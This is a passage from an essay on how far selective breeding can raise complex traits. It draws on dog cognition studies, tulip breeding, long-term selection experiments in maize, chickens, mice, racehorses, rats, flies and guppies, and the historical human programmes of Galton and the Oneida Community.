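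*Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* (Junttila, Valros and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,002 dogs, from twelve breeds and a mixed-breed group, that had taken a commercial test battery in Finland. All the tests used food. In one, the dog had to reach a treat through the open end of a transparent cylinder without first bumping into the side. In another, it had to walk round a V-shaped fence. Others tested whether it could follow a pointing hand or a glance, and what it did when a box that had opened four times would no longer open.

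Breeds differed on five of the seven cognitive tests. Border collies and Australian shepherds were among the best on the cylinder test, which measures self-control, and border collies got round the fence faster than Labradors. Breed, age and sex together explained only 8 per cent of the variation on the cylinder test, 4 per cent in following gestures and 2 per cent in the time taken to get round the fence.

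Breeds differed significantly on every test except memory and reasoning, which are arguably the closest to what IQ tests measure. In the memory test, a dog waited up to two and a half minutes and then had to recall which of three bowls hid a treat. In the reasoning test, the tester lifted one of two bowls to show that it was empty, and the dog had to infer that the food was under the other. About a third of the dogs seemed to understand this.

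Each dog had only six attempts at the reasoning test and four at the memory test, so these results could easily have missed small differences. Centuries of breeding may still have affected dogs' intelligence. Junttila and colleagues note an opposite result from Gnanadesikan and colleagues, who found that genetic relatedness among breeds accounted for a significant share of the variation in reasoning, memory and self-control.

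Later work mostly concerns learning from people. *Natural Born Detourers* reports that working breeds were better at learning from others how to get round a barrier, and that the advantage depended on their ancestry. Bray and colleagues tested 375 puppies and found that their performance in tasks involving people was highly heritable. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, accept the heritability but object that without control conditions nobody can tell whether the puppies were especially sensitive to human communication or good at the tasks for other reasons.

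A breeder could use the result either way, since selection works on the score whatever produces it. Upbringing is a harder problem when comparing breeds. *Impact of Training Discipline and Experience on Inhibitory Control and Cognitive Performance*, from 2024, cites evidence that highly trained working and sporting dogs outperform dogs with only basic obedience training, and suggests that experience may matter as much as genes. People tend to train border collies more than pugs, so a difference in their scores could come from training as well as genes.

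### Nobody seems to have bred dogs for general problem-solving

*Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* describes how people selected dogs for herding, hunting and obedience. People have also selected them for guarding, company and looks. There seems to be no record of anyone testing dogs on a broad set of unfamiliar problems and breeding from the best scorers for generations. Popular rankings of clever breeds mostly reflect how many repetitions a dog needs to learn a command, which is closer to obedience than to problem-solving.

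Guide dogs are perhaps the nearest case, since the organisations that breed them keep careful records and need capable animals. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 of the traits that two such organisations score. The 17 include anxiety in new places, fear of noise, distraction by other dogs and discomfort when the harness touches the dog's back, but not problem-solving. The choice makes sense for the job, because only about 60 per cent of the dogs that enter assistance training graduate, and most of the rest fail because of their behaviour.

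The heritabilities in this study ranged from 0.08 to 0.21. By the breeder's equation, choosing the top tenth as parents would raise the next generation's average by 0.14 to 0.37 SDs, depending on the trait. Earlier estimates were higher. *Holding back the genes*, a 2014 review, gives 0.46 for fear and 0.44 for overall success in training, and adds that guide-dog programmes had used such estimates to raise their success rates. Riser and colleagues suggest that past selection may have reduced the variation in their population. Small samples also produce erratic estimates. In *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training*, a study of drug-detection dogs, the heritability of qualifying was 0.84 in German shepherds and 0.17 in Labradors, each with a standard error of about 0.3.

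Selection has therefore improved a complicated behavioural outcome in dogs, where people seriously tried. Service-dog breeders have been selecting for many generations, but Riser and colleagues report that formal selection on each dog's estimated genetic merit has covered only a handful of behavioural traits. Two forms of touch sensitivity were added to the selection index in 2018, and fear of noises and objects was added in 2019.

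The absence of genius dogs proves very little about whether selection for problem-solving would work in dogs, because nobody has tried it. There would be no genius dogs today whether or not it would work. The critics would have evidence if breeders had selected a line of dogs on problem-solving for many generations without any improvement.

Shepherds and hunters probably did select for intelligence indirectly to some extent, because cleverer dogs would have been useful to them. But they would have favoured it only where it helped with the job, and different jobs can favour opposing traits. Junttila and colleagues found that Malinois and German shepherds were among the worst at the cylinder test. They suggest this is because police and protection work calls for fast reactions, which often go with poor self-control. Owners also may not want a resourceful dog. In Morrill's data, Chesapeake Bay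 retriever ancestry was associated with a tendency to damage doors and escape from enclosures.

Dog breeders had time to select for intelligence, but for most of the history of modern breeds they selected for ears, coats and legs. Morrill and colleagues put that history at 50 to 80 generations, which in humans would take 1,250 to 2,000 years at 25 years per generation.

### The health costs of closed breeds

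Dog breeding does support one objection to selective breeding, that it can harm the animals. A kennel club normally registers a puppy only if both parents belong to the breed, so every dog descends from the same founders and no new variants can enter from outside. *Genetic analysis of the modern Australian labradoodle dog breed* (Ali, Evans and colleagues, 2020) states that many of the roughly 350 recognised breeds have unusually high rates of particular diseases, and that this is one reason crosses such as the labradoodle have become fashionable.

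Wade, Nuttall and Liu (2023), in *Comprehensive analysis of geographic and breed-purpose influences on genetic diversity*, put the life expectancy of Dobermans at 9.1 years, with heart disease causing 28 per cent of deaths. In four long stretches of the genome, at least 90 per cent of the 3,226 dogs in the study had lost all variation. If a harmful variant lies in such a stretch, breeders can't remove it by choosing among the dogs that lack variation there, since they all carry it.

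*Comparative Analysis of Genome Diversity in Bullmastiff Dogs* (Mortlock, Khatkar and Williamson, 2016) estimated the breed's effective population size at about 29 from DNA and 41 from pedigrees. On average, about 16 per cent of a dog's genome consisted of long stretches in which the copies from its mother and father were identical. By Robertson's formula, a population with an effective size of 29 loses 1.7 per cent of its genetic variance in each generation through chance alone, and has about 42 per cent left after fifty generations. With an effective size of 500, it would still have 95 per cent. A closed breed of this size is therefore a poor guide to the limits of selection, because it loses much of the variation that selection needs.

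Hsu, Williamson and Khatkar (2023), in *Identification of Genomic Signatures in Bullmastiff Dogs Using Composite Selection Signals Analysis*, attribute some health problems to single faulty genes and others to interactions among many genes. A larger breeding population would considerably reduce the harm from single genes, since most faulty variants do damage only when a dog inherits two copies.

It wouldn't help when the desired variant itself does the damage. One of the FGF4 insertions that shorten the legs also makes the discs of the spine degenerate early, which is why dachshunds are so prone to slipped discs. This is the kind of pleiotropy Denton warned about, and breeders accepted it for the sake of the dachshund's shape. The effect is severe partly because the variant is so powerful. Thousands of weak variants, each only slightly more common than before, wouldn't necessarily do comparable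 harm, although their side effects could add up too.

### How breeders make a new tulip

Tulip breeding is so unlike dog breeding that it is slightly odd to use both in the same argument. A tulip bulb produces small new bulbs, called offsets, that are genetic copies of the parent, so a grower can multiply one good plant indefinitely without further breeding. Growers have copied the red and yellow tulip 'Keizerskroon' this way since the eighteenth century, and it is still on sale.

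To create a new variety, a breeder crosses two tulips and sows the seed. The seedlings usually need five to seven years to flower. The breeder then picks a handful out of thousands and discards the rest. Multiplying the chosen bulbs is also slow, because each yields only two or three usable offsets a year. If the stock doubles annually, it takes twenty years to turn one bulb into a million. Even a breeder who crossed each new generation as soon as it flowered would see perhaps six or seven generations in a working life.

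Copying also makes repeated selection less necessary. An offset preserves the favourable combinations of variants that sexual reproduction breaks up. A tulip breeder can therefore stop after one lucky cross and sell copies of the result, without having to raise the average of a whole population. Some new tulips don't require a cross. The frilled parrot tulips arose from mutations in bulbs that growers were already copying.

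Breeders have also used two methods that have no human counterpart. The first is crossing species. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch grower D. W. Lefeber crossed garden tulips with *Tulipa fosteriana*, a wild species from Central Asia with very large red flowers. The offspring, now sold as Darwin Hybrids, were taller and bigger than the garden tulips. A single cross like this adds many genetic variants that the garden population never had. Humans can't be crossed this way because no other human species is still alive.

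The second method is changing the number of chromosomes. Most garden tulips have 24, in two sets of twelve. Many Darwin Hybrids have 36, because one parent contributed two sets instead of the usual one. Extra sets tend to make plant cells larger and the plants more vigorous. Plants with three sets are largely sterile, because three sets can't divide evenly into eggs and pollen, but this matters little to growers who rely on offsets. In humans, an extra set of chromosomes almost always causes death before or soon after birth.

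### The striped tulips had a virus

The most celebrated tulips didn't come from breeding. During the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, buyers paid the highest prices for flowers with red or purple flames on white or yellow, such as 'Semper Augustus'. Growers said that these tulips had "broken", because a plain one could come up striped the following spring. They tried many ways to make this happen, but none worked reliably.

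In the 1920s, Dorothy Cayley of the John Innes Horticultural Institution in London grafted tissue from the bulbs of "broken", or streaked, tulips into healthy bulbs, which then produced streaked flowers too. The cause was a virus that aphids carry from plant to plant. It disrupts the red and purple pigments in the outer layer of the petals, so the white or yellow underneath shows in streaks. It also weakens the plant, which then produces fewer and smaller offsets. This kept the finest tulips scarce and helped keep them expensive.

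Tulip offsets inherit the virus from the parent bulb, but seeds don't. A gardener who sowed seed from the best striped tulips got plants with plain flowers, which became striped only if they later caught the virus. In the breeder's equation, this is a large selection differential multiplied by a heritability of zero. The striped tulips sold today under the name Rembrandt are free of the virus, and their stripes are genetic.

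The famous tulips are weak evidence that breeders can isolate a trait, because their appearance was partly the result of a plant disease. They do show that people can prize a trait, pay fortunes for it and choose parents by it even when it isn't heritable. Researchers can test whether intelligence is heritable, and the estimates cited earlier are well above zero.

### Why there is no blue tulip

Breeders have wanted a blue tulip for centuries, but the "blue" varieties on sale are violet or lilac. Tulips make delphinidin, the pigment that gives delphiniums their colour, but in a tulip petal it normally looks purple. Its colour depends on conditions inside the cell, such as acidity, certain colourless companion molecules, and metals such as iron. In the purple variety 'Murasakizuisho', the base of each petal is blue because the cells there contain far more iron than those above. No known tulip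 has this chemistry across the whole flower, so breeders have no fully blue tulip to breed from.

Black is a slightly different case because breeders can approach it gradually. The amount of purple pigment varies from plant to plant, so they can cross dark tulips with one another and keep the darkest offspring. This has produced varieties such as 'Queen of Night', whose purple is so deep that it looks black in poor light. A truly black tulip would need a black pigment, which tulip petals don't make.

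These failures are real limits on breeding, but they have little to do with complexity. Petal colour is far simpler than a mind, yet breeders failed to produce a blue tulip because the necessary variation was missing. They were able to breed darker tulips because petals already varied in darkness by small steps. If breeding worked on simple traits and failed on graded ones, as the critics claim, breeders should have succeeded with blue and failed with darkness.

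Intelligence is more like darkness in tulips than blueness, because people already differ in it, and a good part of the difference is associated with common genetic variants that breeders could in principle make more frequent. An intellect far beyond any human one might still need variants that no human carries, just as a blue tulip would need variants that no tulip carries. That would limit how far selection could go, but selection could still raise the average.

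### What a fair trial would require

Someone testing whether selection can keep raising a complex mental trait would have to score every candidate on it, breed from the best, and repeat this for many generations. They would need enough parents to avoid losing useful variants by chance. They would also need an unselected line kept in the same conditions, because otherwise the effects of better food or training could be mistaken for genetic progress.

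Neither dog breeding nor tulip breeding closely resembles selecting humans for intelligence. Tulips have no mental traits, and their breeders select a plant once and then copy it. Dog breeders selected repeatedly, but mostly for appearance or particular jobs, in small closed populations and without an unselected line for comparison. Dogs' coats and legs support the objection's first premise, that breeders can isolate particular traits. Their behaviour supports something closer to the second, that complex traits depend on many genes. But herding and success in guide-dog training have both responded to selection, which is evidence against the objection's unstated premise that selection works only on traits a breeder can isolate. Tulips provide no evidence for that premise. Better evidence has to come from other species, in which breeders and laboratories have run trials much closer to the proposed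 design.

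## How far have breeders pushed complex traits, including learning ability?

Breeders have selected on some highly polygenic traits for more than a century, and several laboratories have kept unselected lines for comparison. The largest changes are in crops and farm animals, where the trait is usually a weight or a chemical percentage. Experiments on learning in rats, flies and fish are more relevant to intelligence, but most have been much shorter.

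### Oil and protein in maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, set out to change the composition of maize kernels. All the kernels on an ear have the same mother plant, so he could analyse some and sow others. He tested 163 ears of one variety and founded a high-oil line from the 24 with the most oil. He also started lines for low oil, high protein and low protein. His successors have continued the selection for over a hundred generations without bringing in outside plants.

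The original maize contained 4 to 6 per cent oil and 8 to 12 per cent protein. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, after a hundred generations of selection the high and low oil lines contained 20 and 1 per cent oil, and the high and low protein lines contained 32 and 4 per cent protein. The geneticist James Crow, quoted by Hsu in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, said the two oil lines differed by some 32 times the original standard deviation. If the starting average was about 5 per cent oil, the high line rose by roughly 25 standard deviations and the low line fell by roughly 7.

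The maize changed by 25 SDs in a hundred generations, or a quarter of an SD per generation. On the IQ scale, that would be less than 4 points per generation, well below the 10.5 in the earlier worked example. No single step was large, but the maize went so far because people kept selecting it for a century. A hundred human generations would take about 2,500 years.

Oil content is clearly polygenic. Researchers crossed the high and low lines at generation 70, let the descendants mate at random for ten generations to break up linked stretches of DNA, then looked for regions associated with oil. Hill reports that they found about 50, none of which accounted for more than about 0.3 points of a 17-point difference between the lines. The effects were essentially additive. Breeders had moved the trait far outside its original range without isolating these regions, which no one could locate until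 decades later.

The low-oil and low-protein lines have stopped responding to selection, but a kernel's oil content can't fall below zero. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt in the low-oil line to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts, and the halt in the low-protein line to physiology. Hill suggests that a seed with any less protein would not survive. When breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the lines responded quickly, which showed that plenty of variation remained. Most of that variation came from the founding plants, though Hill thinks later mutations must have contributed.

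The high-oil and high-protein lines yield much less grain than commercial maize, which breeders selected for yield. Yield depends on almost everything a plant does. To measure the breeders' progress, researchers grew old varieties from stored seed next to new ones, and found that yield had risen by about 1 per cent for each year of introduction over seventy years.

### Chickens and dairy cows

Meat chickens, or broilers, changed much faster. Researchers have kept a line of 1957 chickens without selection so they can compare it with modern birds. In a trial with commercial birds from 2001, the 1957 birds weighed 0.81 kg at eight weeks and the modern ones 3.95 kg. Breast yield had risen from 11.4 to 21.3 per cent. The researchers also compared the birds on old and modern feed and found that at least 80 per cent of the difference was genetic. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare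 on Meat Quality* reports that the 2001 bird reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while the 1957 line took more than 100.

The chickens also show that whether progress from selection looks linear depends partly on the scale used. The weight advantage of commercial broilers over the unselected line grew by an average of 68 grams a year from 1957 to 1991, and by 82 grams a year over the next ten years. As a percentage of the bird's weight, though, the annual gain fell from about 4 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

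Broilers still have genetic variation for breeders to select on. Hill notes that chicken breeds have lost about half the gene variants found in their wild ancestor, mostly early in domestication, yet the heritability of body weight in broilers is still around 25 per cent.

This growth harmed the birds' health. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that muscle outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen, which makes the birds prone to ascites, an often fatal build-up of fluid in the abdomen. The review of cardiovascular health, however, warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes heart failure. Growth also conflicts with reproduction. Broilers' parents carry the same genes for rapid growth, and farmers have increasingly restricted their feed, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*. Selection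 also weakened the birds' legs and lowered their survival, but leg health and survival improved once breeders began selecting for them.

Dairy cattle breed more slowly. Because bulls don't give milk, breeders traditionally judged a bull by his daughters' milk, which meant waiting at least five years. Even so, the average American Holstein's annual milk yield roughly doubled between 1957, when it was 5,859 kg, and the late 2000s. Genetic change accounts for more than half of the increase.

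Since 2009, breeders have used genomic selection, choosing young animals by predictions from their DNA. The US Department of Agriculture tested the method on bulls whose daughters had already produced milk. Predictions of milk yield from the bulls' ancestry alone had an accuracy of 0.32, and adding DNA data raised it to between 0.56 and 0.58. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that breeders then stopped waiting for a bull's daughters to produce milk before breeding from him. The average age at which a bull fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half, and the annual genetic gain in milk traits rose by 50 to 100 per cent.

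Milk yield is also polygenic. A team led by Paul VanRaden, whom Hsu also quotes, found that for most dairy traits the genetic effects were spread evenly across all the chromosomes, and expected progress to continue for many generations. The main biological drawback was lower fertility, and breeders have since added fertility to their selection criteria. But each added criterion weakens selection on the others.

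### Half a century of mice

The longest selection experiment on mice began in 1969 at a research institute in Dummerstorf, in northern Germany. Its founders crossed eight strains to make one varied population. Their successors have selected several lines from it and kept an unselected line of 125 to 200 breeding pairs. Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic characterization of the world’s longest selection experiment in mouse*, report these results:

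| Trait under selection | Generations of selection | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Size and weight of first litter (two lines) | 189 and 187 | doubled |
| Body weight at six weeks | 177 | tripled |
| Protein in the body at six weeks | 152 | doubled |
| Distance run on a treadmill without training | 117 | tripled |

Treadmill running is the most interesting of these traits to compare with intelligence. Like test performance, it depends on many parts of the body working together and on the animal's willingness to keep going. The researchers didn't need to know which of these factors they were improving.

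Palma-Vera and colleagues saw no obvious harm to health or lifespan except in the heavy line, whose mice are obese. But one of the two fertile lines averages only 2.7 litters in a lifetime, compared with 5.8 in the other. Selecting only for the number of pups might have produced larger litters of smaller, weaker young, so the breeders also took litter weight into account. *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription* reports that they selected one of these lines for 162 generations using a score equal to 1.6 times the number of pups plus the weight of the whole litter in grams.

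The selected lines are now severely inbred. Stretches of DNA in which both copies are identical cover 65 to 78 per cent of their genomes, compared with 45 per cent in the unselected line. Some of this inbreeding dates from 2011, when the institute moved the mice to a new building and bred each selected line from fewer than 25 pairs. More than 89 per cent of the variants in the selected lines also occur in the unselected one, which suggests that the extreme mice mostly carry new combinations of variants the founders already had.

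### Have racehorses stopped getting faster?

Thoroughbreds are the usual example of selection reaching a limit. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the biologist Mark Denny fitted statistical models to race records and concluded that the best horses were already close to a maximum speed. Live Science's *Kentucky Derby Horses More Fragile, But Not Faster* reports that winning times levelled off in the Kentucky Derby in 1949, the Preakness Stakes in 1971 and the Belmont Stakes in 1973. Denny suspected that breeders were now producing more fragile horses instead of faster ones.

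All three are fairly long races for elite horses. Sharman and Wilson (2015), in *Racehorses are getting faster*, analysed 616,084 times from British races of all lengths, adjusting for the softness of the ground and other conditions. They found that winners of elite sprints got 0.11 per cent faster each year between 1997 and 2012. The predicted winning time over six furlongs (1.2 km) fell from 72.92 to 71.74 seconds, a gain of more than seven horse lengths, while the average winning margin in such races is 1.28 lengths. Elite winners over middle distances improved by only 0.02 per cent a year, and those over long distances didn't improve. Denny was therefore roughly right about the races he studied, but wrong to generalise to the whole breed.

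Racehorses can get faster through changes in training and riding style as well as through breeding. Times fell quickly around 1900, for example, when jockeys adopted a new posture. To separate genes from other causes, Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, combined the pedigrees of 76,960 horses with their race times. Genetic change accounted for about 60 per cent of the recent improvement in sprints, 55 per cent over middle distances and 17 per cent over long ones. In sprints, it made horses about 0.05 per cent faster each year. Horses differ much less in speed than chickens do in weight, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but Sharman and Wilson still call the genetic improvement slow by livestock standards.

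Sharman and Wilson think the likely reasons are low heritability, long generations and weak selection. The heritability of speed was only 0.12 in sprints and middle-distance races and 0.07 in long ones. Earlier researchers had often reported higher figures, perhaps because well-bred horses tend to go to good trainers. When Sharman and Wilson left trainers out of their model, the estimate for sprints doubled to 0.24. A generation takes more than nine years. From the response they observed, they calculated that breeders had in effect been selecting the fastest 28 per cent of horses for sprints and more than 80 per cent for long races, which is very weak selection. Breeders also pay for fashionable pedigrees, and the rules ban artificial insemination, which limits how many foals the best stallions can father.

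Inbreeding may be a further obstacle. Asadollahpour Nanaei, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic change and selection patterns in thoroughbred racing horses*, sequenced the genome of Phar Lap, an Australian champion who died in 1932, and compared it with modern horses' genomes. They estimate that the breed's effective population size has fallen about sixfold since the 1920s, to around 58. Another team, using different data, estimates it at 330 worldwide. Horses that inherit more long stretches of identical DNA from both parents are less likely ever to race.

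A physical limit may still be part of the explanation, particularly over long distances. But slow progress alone doesn't prove there is one, because low heritability and weak selection would produce the same pattern.

### Maze-bright and maze-dull rats

The best-known attempt to breed for learning ability began at Berkeley in the 1920s. The psychologist Robert Tryon ran each of 142 rats 19 times through a maze with 17 choice points and counted how often it entered a blind alley. In each generation, he mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another and did the same with those that made the most. By the seventh generation, the two lines' error counts hardly overlapped. He kept selecting for well over a dozen more generations, but the gap barely widened.

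Tryon took precautions that many later researchers neglected. He recorded errors with an automatic device, which matters because people's expectations can affect how they handle and score animals. Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode showed this in 1963 by giving students ordinary rats and telling some that their rats came from a bright line and others that theirs came from a dull one. The supposedly bright rats did better. Tryon also had mothers from each line rear pups from the other, and the difference persisted. But he had no unselected line, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the bright line improving and how much from the dull line getting worse.

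It also doesn't show what the bright rats were better at. Tryon (1942) warned against using the phrase "maze ability" for performance in one maze, since it implied a "general capacity to learn all kinds of mazes". Lloyd Searle tested this in *The organization of hereditary maze-brightness and maze-dullness* (1949). He gave rats from both lines a range of tasks and took thirty measures of their learning, motivation and emotion. The bright rats did better in Tryon's maze and some similar ones, but on other tasks the dull rats did as well or better.

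The lines also differed in temperament. The bright rats were keener on food than the dull rats and less motivated to escape from water. The dull rats seemed frightened by the mechanical parts of the apparatus, such as the doors. Tryon's maze had food at the end and doors along the way, so a hungry rat that didn't mind doors would make fewer errors whether or not it was a better learner. Searle found no evidence that the bright rats were more intelligent in general.

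Tryon's selection worked, but the score he selected on reflected appetite and nervousness as well as learning. The result supports part of the critics' case, because it shows that a breeder can raise a test score without raising general ability. It is weaker evidence about whether general ability would respond to selection, since Tryon never selected on it.

Researchers at McGill University bred rats for their performance in the Hebb–Williams maze, a box with movable walls in which a rat solves a series of different problems. The maze was intended as a rough intelligence test. William Thompson reported in 1954 that selection had separated bright and dull lines within six generations.

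### How rearing changed the difference

Roderick Cooper and John Zubek used descendants of the McGill lines in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability of bright and dull rats* (1958). They raised 43 young rats for about forty days, some in bare cages and the rest in cages with ramps, tunnels, swings and other objects. They then tested these rats in the Hebb–Williams maze and compared them with rats raised in ordinary laboratory cages. The table shows the average number of errors.

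| Rearing conditions | Bright line | Dull line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 169.7 | 169.5 | none |
| Ordinary cages | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Enriched cages | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |

In ordinary cages, where the selection had taken place, the bright rats made far fewer errors than the dull ones. In bare cages, the bright rats did as badly as the dull ones. In enriched cages, the dull rats nearly caught up with the bright ones. They made 44 fewer errors than dull rats from ordinary cages, so a few weeks with toys had improved their performance about as much as generations of breeding had improved the bright line's.

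The experiment was small, with 9 to 13 rats in each of the new groups, and the figures for ordinary cages came from an earlier study. Cooper and Zubek also recognised that the maze might have been too easy to separate the best rats, so the test could have missed an advantage in the bright line. This wouldn't explain the result in bare cages, though. A gain that breeders achieve under one kind of upbringing may therefore shrink or disappear under another. A human breeding programme might likewise raise scores among well-schooled children and do little for neglected ones.

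### Fruit flies that learn faster

*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002) describes a longer experiment by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki. They let flies lay eggs on either orange-flavoured or pineapple-flavoured jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained bitter quinine. The researchers then replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn preference for one flavour wouldn't help.

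From about the fifteenth generation, flies in the selected populations clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter hours earlier. The experiment ran for 51 generations, with unselected populations for comparison. Mery and Kawecki traced the improvement to both faster learning and better memory.

The gain was broader than the one in Tryon's rats. The selected flies also did better with flavours that neither they nor their ancestors had met in the experiment. In a later study, the same group taught flies to associate a smell with being shaken, and the selected lines were again better at avoiding the smell. These results rule out the possibility that selection had only changed the flies' preferences for fruit, but the range of tasks is still narrow, since all of them involve connecting a smell or taste with something unpleasant.

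Selecting flies for learning ability also had drawbacks. Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from the selected lines survived less well than others when they had to compete for scarce food. Burger and colleagues (2008) found that the adults' lives were about 15 per cent shorter than those of unselected flies. They also found that flies from lines other researchers had selected for long life were worse at learning when young. Because the trade-off appeared both when flies were selected for learning and when they were selected for long life, it is unlikely to be an accident of inbreeding in one set of lines.

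### Guppies with larger brains

In *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected fish by brain weight relative to body length rather than by performance. They had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they let pairs breed first, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains. After only two generations, the brains of the two sets of lines differed by about 9 per cent. As with Tryon's rats, the lines were bred in opposite directions, so only part of the gap is an increase over the starting population.

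The team then trained fish to find food by telling apart cards with different numbers of symbols. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but there was no such difference between the males. The large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. In a 2019 study, Kotrschal's group found that their lives were also about 22 per cent shorter.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, doubted that a single test, in which only one sex benefited, showed that larger brains make fish cleverer. Later experiments partly answered their objection. Large-brained males learned a maze faster, and large-brained females were more likely to survive among predators. But it is fair to object to using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, since different parts of a brain do different things and needn't grow together. Stephanie Fong and colleagues demonstrated this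 in 2021 by selecting guppies for the relative size of one region, the telencephalon. It changed substantially within four generations, while the other regions stayed the same.

### What carries over to humans

The rats and flies changed within a few generations even though nobody knew which genes were involved, and heritable scores in humans should respond similarly at first. The evidence for very large gains comes from other experiments, on maize, chickens and mice. Nobody seems to have selected animals on a broad set of problems for a hundred generations, so the 25 SDs gained by the high-oil maize are weak evidence of how much selection could raise intelligence.

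Human intelligence is harder to measure than oil content or body weight. Those traits have fixed units, so breeders can measure them as easily after selection as before it, but an IQ score only compares a person with others of the same age. If breeding raised the average by several SDs, existing tests would be too easy for the candidates and could not tell them apart. Psychologists would have to design harder tests without an existing population of such people to try them on.

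An IQ test, however, is much broader than Tryon's maze. As Hsu points out, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so selection on the total score would favour variants that help with many of them. Given Searle's results with rats, a breeder would still need to check whether each generation had also improved on unfamiliar tasks that played no part in the selection.

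Human generations are also very long. Tryon separated his lines in seven generations, which would take 175 years in humans at 25 years per generation, and Mery and Kawecki's fifteen generations would take 375 years. Dairy breeders sped up breeding by selecting on DNA, but still had to wait for the animals to mature.

Breeders of plants and laboratory animals can discard most candidates and mate the rest as they please, so racehorse breeding may be a better guide to what a voluntary human programme would achieve. Thousands of private owners choose the matings, partly on reputation, and the best-bred offspring get the best training, which makes their genes look better than they are. Even with large prizes, horses' speed has improved slowly. Human intelligence is probably much more heritable than a horse's speed, which would help, but people may be less willing to choose their own partners for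 one trait than owners are to choose their horses' mates that way.

Breeders' progress also depends on how far natural selection has already pushed a trait in the same direction. Wild chickens gained nothing from enormous breasts, so natural selection left breeders plenty of room to enlarge them. The ancestors of horses ran from predators for millions of years, so any easy improvements in speed had probably spread long before people bred horses for racing. Intelligence may be more like speed, since human ancestors presumably benefited from it too. Hill cites evidence that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction tend to respond more slowly to upward than to downward selection.

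But natural selection stops improving a trait when further improvement does more harm than good, which can happen well below the physical limit. The flies had not reached their limit, because they became better learners within fifteen generations. In the wild, the larvae's weakness in competing for food might have prevented this, but in the laboratory the researchers could provide enough. Many humans now have plenty of food too, so some of the disadvantages that once held back intelligence may no longer matter much. Other disadvantages would still matter, and parents would hardly accept a life 15 or 22 per cent shorter for their children in exchange for faster learning.

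## What would breeding humans require, and what happened when it was tried?

At 25 to 30 years per generation, ten generations of human breeding would take 250 to 300 years. A programme finishing in 2026 would have begun between 1726 and 1776, and every generation since would have had to keep to the plan.

### How strongly could anyone select?

In the earlier worked example, only the top tenth of men and women became parents. Chicken breeders can select this strongly because a hen lays hundreds of eggs. If only a tenth of women became mothers, each would need 20 children to keep the population from shrinking. The table shows what weaker selection would achieve with the same heritability of 0.4.

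| Who becomes a parent | Children each mother needs | First-generation gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of men and of women | 20 | 10.5 |
| Top tenth of men, top half of women | 4 | 7.7 |
| Top half of men and of women | 4 | 4.8 |
| Everyone except the lowest tenth | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Under the second rule, each selected man would father about 20 children by five women, which would mean widespread sperm donation or the end of ordinary marriage. The third rule would allow marriage, but half of all adults would have to remain childless. Two generations under the third rule would also achieve less than one under the first.

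These figures also assume that everybody complies. If the programme produced a tenth of all births and everyone else had children as before, the national average would rise by only about one point instead of 10.5. Volunteers could build a larger lead as a separate group, but only if their children married within it. When someone from the group marries an outsider of average genetic value, their children inherit half the lead on average. If those children also marry outsiders, the grandchildren inherit a quarter.

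### Galton's proposal

Francis Galton, who studied inheritance, wanted to breed people. In an 1865 magazine essay, *Hereditary Talent and Character*, he imagined a country that examined its young people in body and mind and paid the best to marry one another. Each couple would marry in Westminster Abbey and receive £5,000, a fortune at the time. Galton later coined the word "eugenics" for the improvement of human stock.

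Galton presented his breeding scheme as a fantasy, and nobody carried it out, but in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he argued in earnest that several generations of well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race. His evidence came from the families of judges, statesmen, scientists and other eminent men, whose close relatives were eminent more often than their distant ones. But a judge's son also got money, schooling and connections from his family, and Galton had no way to separate their effects from those of heredity.

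### The Oneida Community

The first organised attempt began in 1869 at the Oneida Community, a Christian commune of about 300 people in New York State. Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, had read Galton and Darwin. Members regarded all the men and women as married to one another, practised birth control and raised their children communally, so the leaders could choose who would have children together without breaking up marriages.

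Noyes and Noyes, who were both born of the experiment, report in *The Oneida Community Experiment in Stirpiculture* that 53 young women signed a pledge to become "martyrs to science" if necessary and to give up motherhood if the founder judged them unfit. Thirty-eight young men made a similar offer. Eighty-one people had become parents by 1879, and 58 of their children had been born alive.

The selection was mild. During a typical period of about fifteen months, a committee approved 42 of 51 applications to have a child. If it had turned down the nine least intelligent applicants, the approved parents would have averaged 4.7 IQ points above the whole group of applicants. With a heritability of 0.4, their children would have gained 1.9 points. The average IQ of 58 children varies by about two points through chance alone, so even a modern test could not have reliably detected the gain. Selection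 may have been somewhat stronger, since the committee itself proposed perhaps a quarter of the matches and ten men fathered 28 of the children. But the community ranked spiritual qualities above intellectual ones, and the founder, whom members considered the most spiritually advanced, fathered nine of the children.

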